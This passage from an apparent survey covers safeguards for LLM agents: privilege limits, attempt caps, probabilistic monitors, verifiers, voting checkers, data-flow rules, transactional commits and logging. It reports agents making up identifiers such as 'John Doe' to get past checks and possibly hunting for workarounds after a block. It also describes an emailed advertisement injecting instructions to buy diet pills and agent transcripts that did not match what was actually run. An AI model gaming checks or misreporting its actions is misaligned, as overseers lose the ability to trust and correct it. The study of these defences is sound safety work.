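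Least privilege, the practice of giving a program only the access that its task requires, removes opportunities for misbehaviour. An agent without a payment tool can't make payments, however often it would misuse the tool if it had one. But it is hard to know in advance what a task requires. In *Environment Steering*, Summers, Raghunath and colleagues (2026) tested nine existing defences on AgentDyn, a benchmark that hides attacks in what an agent reads while it works. Two of the defences restrict access: Tool Filter, which disables tools that seem unnecessary, and Progent, which limits what each tool may do. Both kept the attack success rate low, but agents using them completed few of their tasks.

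People who grant privileges one at a time can also miss dangerous combinations. *Unsafe Only in Combination* gives the example of an untrusted message, a private database and a tool that sends data out. Each is useful by itself, but together they let whoever wrote the message extract the data.

A limit on attempts also removes opportunities to misbehave, and it may prevent very little useful work. In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) ran agents whose actions needed a verifier's approval, with up to three attempts at each action. Of 2,414 series of rejections, more than 95% ended after one rejection. Only 28 runs used all three attempts, and in those the verifier gave the same reason each time, so further attempts would probably not have helped. *Bounded Loops* (2026) proposes setting such limits before a run starts, and letting a step end only on a signal outside the agent's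 control.

### A lower rate at each opportunity

Reminders aim to lower the rate itself by showing the agent a rule just before it applies. Letting the agent hand blocked work to a person, voting on each step and selecting less greedily by score can also help. These measures all act at a particular decision, but some harm builds up over several steps that each look harmless, as when a household robot turns on the stove and then leaves the kitchen to fetch a parcel.

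Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, try to predict such harm during the run:

1. An expert writes yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen and whether it has been away for ten minutes. Each combination of answers is a state, and the expert marks the unsafe ones.
2. ProbGuard converts recorded runs into sequences of states and counts how often each state leads to each other one.
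3. It turns the counts into probabilities. In the household tasks it first adds one to the count of every possible move, so that a move missing from the recordings doesn't get a probability of zero.
4. During a run, it calculates the chance of never reaching an unsafe state from the current one. If that chance is below a threshold, it stops the agent or adds a warning to the prompt.

Suppose a robot in a kitchen with the stove on turns it off 90% of the time and leaves the room with the stove still on 10% of the time. If it leaves, it returns within ten minutes 60% of the time and faces the same choice again. Let *u* be the chance that a robot in the kitchen eventually leaves the stove unattended for more than ten minutes. Then *u* = 0.1 × (0.4 + 0.6*u*), which gives 4.3%. For a robot that has just left, the chance is 0.4 + 0.6*u*, or 42.6%. The chance of staying safe drops from 95.7% to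 57.4% when the robot leaves, so a monitor that intervenes when this chance falls below 90% would act then instead of ten minutes later.

The researchers tested this on simulated household tasks with GPT-4o-mini. The last column is a calculation from the other two.

| Response | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed | Unsafe runs per 100 completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 40.6% | 59.4% | 68 |
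| Stop if the chance of staying safe is below 30% | 29.2% | 49.0% | 60 |
| Stop below 50% | 21.4% | 41.1% | 52 |
| Stop below 70% | 5.2% | 20.3% | 26 |
| Stop below 90% | 2.6% | 10.4% | 25 |
| Warn below 90% | 14.1% | 47.7% | 29 |

The strictest setting made unsafe runs rare largely by preventing the agent from finishing tasks. With a warning instead of a stop, the agent completed more than four times as many tasks, with only slightly more unsafe runs per completed task.

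False alarms limit how strict the threshold can be. In a separate driving simulation, a 30% threshold raised no false alarms in safe traffic, a 50% threshold had a false-alarm rate of 75%, and a 70% threshold flagged every safe case. At 30%, the warnings came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds before the violation, so some were too late to help.

ProbGuard also assumes that what happens next depends only on the current state. Self-conditioning, where an agent's earlier errors make later ones more likely, would break that assumption unless the states record the errors. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues learned each household model from 30 runs, but their formal guarantee would require between 530 and about 100,000 runs.

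### Checking proposals before they run

A verifier that blocks unsafe proposals makes them less likely to be executed, but the agent then has to find a safe way to finish the task. In 2,970 runs on τ-bench with two small open models, Sah and colleagues found that the agents rarely did. They report that the verifier caught up to 94% of GPT-OSS-20B's rule-breaking proposals on retail tasks. But even with a verifier that knew the rules, only 0.6% of the runs succeeded without a violation, while 20.9% succeeded but broke a rule.

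In most of the violations, the agent made up an identifier. In one run without a verifier, a customer declined to give personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the test system accepted it. Such violations occurred in nearly all of GPT-OSS-20B's retail runs, with or without a verifier, so the reported catch rate probably covers only the kinds of violation that the verifiers could detect.

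The rejections themselves reduced task success only slightly. Runs with a rejection but no tool error succeeded 18.7% of the time, compared with 21.3% for runs with neither. The increase in computation was clearer, as agents with verifiers used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, interprets the study as evidence that a blocked agent will search for another plan that gets past the check. It also rates the certainty of the finding as very low, because nobody has replicated it. The 28 runs that used up their attempts look more like repetition than a search for workarounds.

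A block may be more reliable with several checkers. In repeated checking with regeneration, which Watts and Sokol, in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, propose, *n* checkers vote on each output. The scaffold accepts the output if at least *k* approve, and otherwise generates a new one. An output that each checker approves with probability *a* passes with probability

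pass(*a*) = Σ C(*n*, *i*) *a*ⁱ(1 − *a*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, for *i* from *k* to *n*

The formula for retrying behind a safety filter then gives the share of accepted outputs that are bad, with pass(*a*) as the acceptance rate for each kind of output. Watts and Sokol tested the method with six checkers and a threshold of four. When a user insisted on a wrong answer to a maths problem, GPT-4o-mini gave in or made some other error 62% of the time. Checking reduced the error rate to 15.6% of accepted answers, at 6.6 times the cost of a single answer.

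In the other test, a customer-service bot built on GPT-3.5 revealed a password in 11 of 50 trial responses (22%), but in only 3.2% of the responses that the checkers accepted. Some of that drop is due to chance in the 50-response sample. In the main test, the bot generated 1,137 responses, of which the checkers correctly rejected 136 and wrongly accepted 32, so it revealed the password in about 15% of responses before checking.

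Watts and Sokol extrapolate from these tests to failure rates of one in a trillion, at 109 to 160 times the cost of an unchecked output. Their proof requires that checkers approve some safe output more often than any unsafe one, which they acknowledge nobody can fully guarantee. Suppose instead that checkers approve safe outputs 90% of the time, but approve one kind of unsafe output, which makes up 1% of all outputs, 95% of the time. Requiring approval from all 50 checkers would raise the unsafe share from 1% of all outputs to 13% of approved outputs.

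### Feedback that repairs and feedback that coaches

A rejection can also include information that helps the agent correct itself. Summers and colleagues propose Environment Steering, which stores every prompt, tool input and tool result in a database and tracks which records contributed to each new value. Before a tool call runs, the scaffold checks these data flows against a set of rules.

Suppose a user asks an agent to reorder a shirt. The agent opens the user's email to get a verification code, finds an advertisement with instructions to buy diet pills, and tries to buy them. The purchase looks normal, but the product number came from an email rather than the order history. The scaffold rejects the call and returns the rule it broke, an explanation, and the records the agent may use instead.

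A comparison on AgentDyn with Qwen3 235B varied only the response to a rule violation. Relative to no defence, ending the run cut task success by 36.2%, retrying with a generic message cut it by 10.5%, and retrying with specific feedback raised it by 6.5%. Attacks almost never succeeded in any of the three versions, so the rules kept the agent safe, while the specific feedback helped it finish its work.

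The rules were specific to each task, and a language model drafted them using examples that the researchers had corrected by hand. On another benchmark, rules that were too strict lowered the task success of one model, Kimi K2.5. When the danger is in the wording of a text, a rule can call a language model to judge it, but that judgement can be wrong.

Specific feedback repairs a mistake when the rule tests what the operator cares about and the agent can't fake the evidence. In the shopping example, the scaffold records where the product number came from, so the easiest way to satisfy the rule is to buy the right product. When the rule tests only a substitute, feedback teaches the agent to pass the check. If a verifier checks only whether an identity check took place, the message "verify the customer first" may lead an agent to ask for a passport number, as one agent in Sah and colleagues'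 study did, or to look up a placeholder name such as John Doe. Sah and colleagues propose rejecting any identifier that has no source earlier in the session, but they haven't tested this.

Details about a rejection help an agent that made an honest mistake as much as one that is looking for a way round the check. An evaluator can tell the two apart by judging the revised actions with a separate test that the agent never sees. AgentDyn's scoring served this purpose in the comparison above, because it counted successful attacks independently of the rules.

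### Committing a whole task at once

Several acceptable actions can add up to an unacceptable result. An agent investigating an outage may read logs that contain a secret key, summarise them and draft a Slack message to the team. Each step is routine, but the message could reveal the key.

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by treating the task as a transaction, a database term for a group of changes that take effect together or not at all. Cordon makes the agent's file changes in a shadow copy, which the agent can read as if the changes were real. It holds messages and other outward actions in an outbox. It also records which earlier results went into each change and message, so it can link the Slack message to the key even if the summary has reworded it. At the end, Cordon checks everything together against the user's request, the agent's permissions and the operator's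 policy, then either applies the changes and sends the messages or discards them all.

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 risky workflows. Without protection, the agent carried out the harmful action in all 45. Defences modelled on existing methods stopped 14 in time, detected five only afterwards and missed 26. Cordon stopped all 45. In one workflow, a routine-looking helper command would have altered a sensitive login configuration. In another, a cleanup command stayed inside its permitted folder but deleted more files than the policy allowed. A cap on deletions also limits the harm from any one mistake, just as a run-time budget limits the total over a run.

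The workflows covered nine variants of each of five kinds of risk that Cordon's rules address, so the result shows that Cordon can enforce its rules, but not that the rules are complete. Even for these kinds of risk, the 95% upper limit on the miss rate after 45 successes is 6.4% if the workflows are independent, and 45% if all nine variants of a risk always have the same outcome. Cordon made no measurable difference to success on two benchmarks of ordinary tasks.

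Cordon can't recall a message after sending it, and it must either block tools it can't monitor or record their use as a breach. The outbox also delays any reply, so an agent that needs an answer before it can continue has to commit part of its work first.

Related designs apply the same principle. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) adds that a system should compensate for effects it can't roll back, as a shop does with a refund. In *Mnemosyne* (2026), the model can only propose actions, fixed code decides which to commit, and no action reaches the outside world without being logged. *LEAP* (2026) runs a fast model's drafts in a copy of the environment and keeps only those that match a stronger model's choices. It is designed for speed and doesn't protect against misbehaviour by the stronger model.

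A sandbox or resettable copy provides only part of this protection. It contains damage while the agent works, but somebody still has to decide which results to bring out, and it may differ from the real system. *SABER* (2026), a coding-agent benchmark unrelated to the safeguard of the same name, notes that its sandboxes don't fully reproduce features such as cloud permissions and long-running services.

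### When every candidate fails

A scaffold also needs a rule for when no candidate passes. In Sah and colleagues' experiment, the scaffold executed the last rejected action after three attempts so that the run could continue. Only one of the 28 runs that reached this default succeeded.

Keeping the current version of a program can be just as bad. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied programs that a language model repeatedly rewrites to make them cheaper to run or easier to maintain. The programs decide whether an agent may act, for example by checking that a user's consent is still valid. In each generation, the model proposes two new versions, and the scaffold tests them along with the current one. If all three fail, the scaffold keeps the current version under one rule and restores the original, which the researchers knew to be correct, under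 another.

An experiment on 42 faulty programs compared keeping the current version with restoring the original when all three versions failed. This happened in six cases with GPT-5.6 Sol as the editor and in eight with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Keeping the current version left an unsafe program running in all 14 cases, while restoring the original left none. This result follows almost directly from how the rules work. A separate analysis of 432 sets of candidates shows how often the choice matters. Keeping the current version left an unsafe program running in 14 of them (3.2%), even though the tests had detected the fault.

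A program version that passed earlier tests isn't always a safe fallback. To save time, some rewritten programs stored a permission and rechecked it only when a local version number changed. The researchers then introduced a new kind of permission that somebody could withdraw without changing that number. In 22 of 48 histories, a scaffold that ranked versions by their old test scores kept choosing an unsafe one, even though a correct one was available each time. Updating the scores eliminated these failures on the original tests, but three of the 48 selected programs still failed on new combinations of events.

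Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend checking the fallback against the current rules and pausing if no version passes. In their main experiment, falling back to an earlier version that still passed produced correct final programs and still saved an average of more than 43% in running costs, not counting the cost of the tests. These were controlled tasks with reliable tests, and a faulty fallback could pass a less reliable test.

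An agent in the middle of a task may fall back on doing nothing or handing over to a person. Neither is safe in every situation, as the example of the lit stove shows, so an operator has to choose a fallback for each kind of task.

### Records that span attempts

Many safeguards start afresh with each action or attempt. Sah and colleagues list this as a limitation of their verifier, which kept no record of safety across a run. Such a record would help because a violation in one attempt is strong evidence about the next attempt at the same task.

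The results for GPT-5.6 Sol under repeated attack suggest how much a scaffold could help by not repeating a combination of scenario and attack after its first violation. About 3% of runs were unsafe, and 11% of combinations had at least one unsafe run in ten. Ten runs of each of 100 combinations would therefore include about 30 unsafe runs. Stopping each combination after its first violation would reduce that to 11. Individual runs would be no safer, and the scaffold would have to detect each violation.

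A refusal should carry over to later attempts too. Suppose an agent rightly declines a request 90% of the time. If the scaffold starts a new conversation after every refusal, the agent has a 41% chance of complying at least once in five independent attempts. A scaffold that kept the refusal on record could send the request to a person instead. Stopping after a violation and escalating after a refusal are both proposals, and these calculations can't replace testing them.

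The scaffold can keep such a record but hide it from the agent, which might otherwise use a list of blocked workarounds to find one that works. The record can also be wrong or out of date, like the old test scores, so each entry should include the rules that applied at the time, and a person should be able to correct the record. Cordon has some of these features. One transaction can cover several retries, and a person's approval applies to one action and one destination for a limited time.

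Logs should also cover the branches that a scaffold discards. If a scaffold makes 16 attempts at each task, and each attempt has a 1% chance of misbehaviour, 100 tasks will include about 16 bad attempts. If the scaffold returns one attempt per task at random, a log of the returned attempts will show about one of them. If the discarded attempts had access to live tools, the other 15 or so may have done harm. Even if they ran in isolation, they are evidence of how often the agent misbehaves, and an operator can't estimate the any-of-*k* probability without them.

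The log has to record what the scaffold executed, not the agent's account of it. In the Hugging Face incident, some transcripts didn't match what the agents had run. For programs that change over time, Zhang and colleagues recommend recording which version ran in each generation, whether its actions were authorised and which conditions the tests covered.
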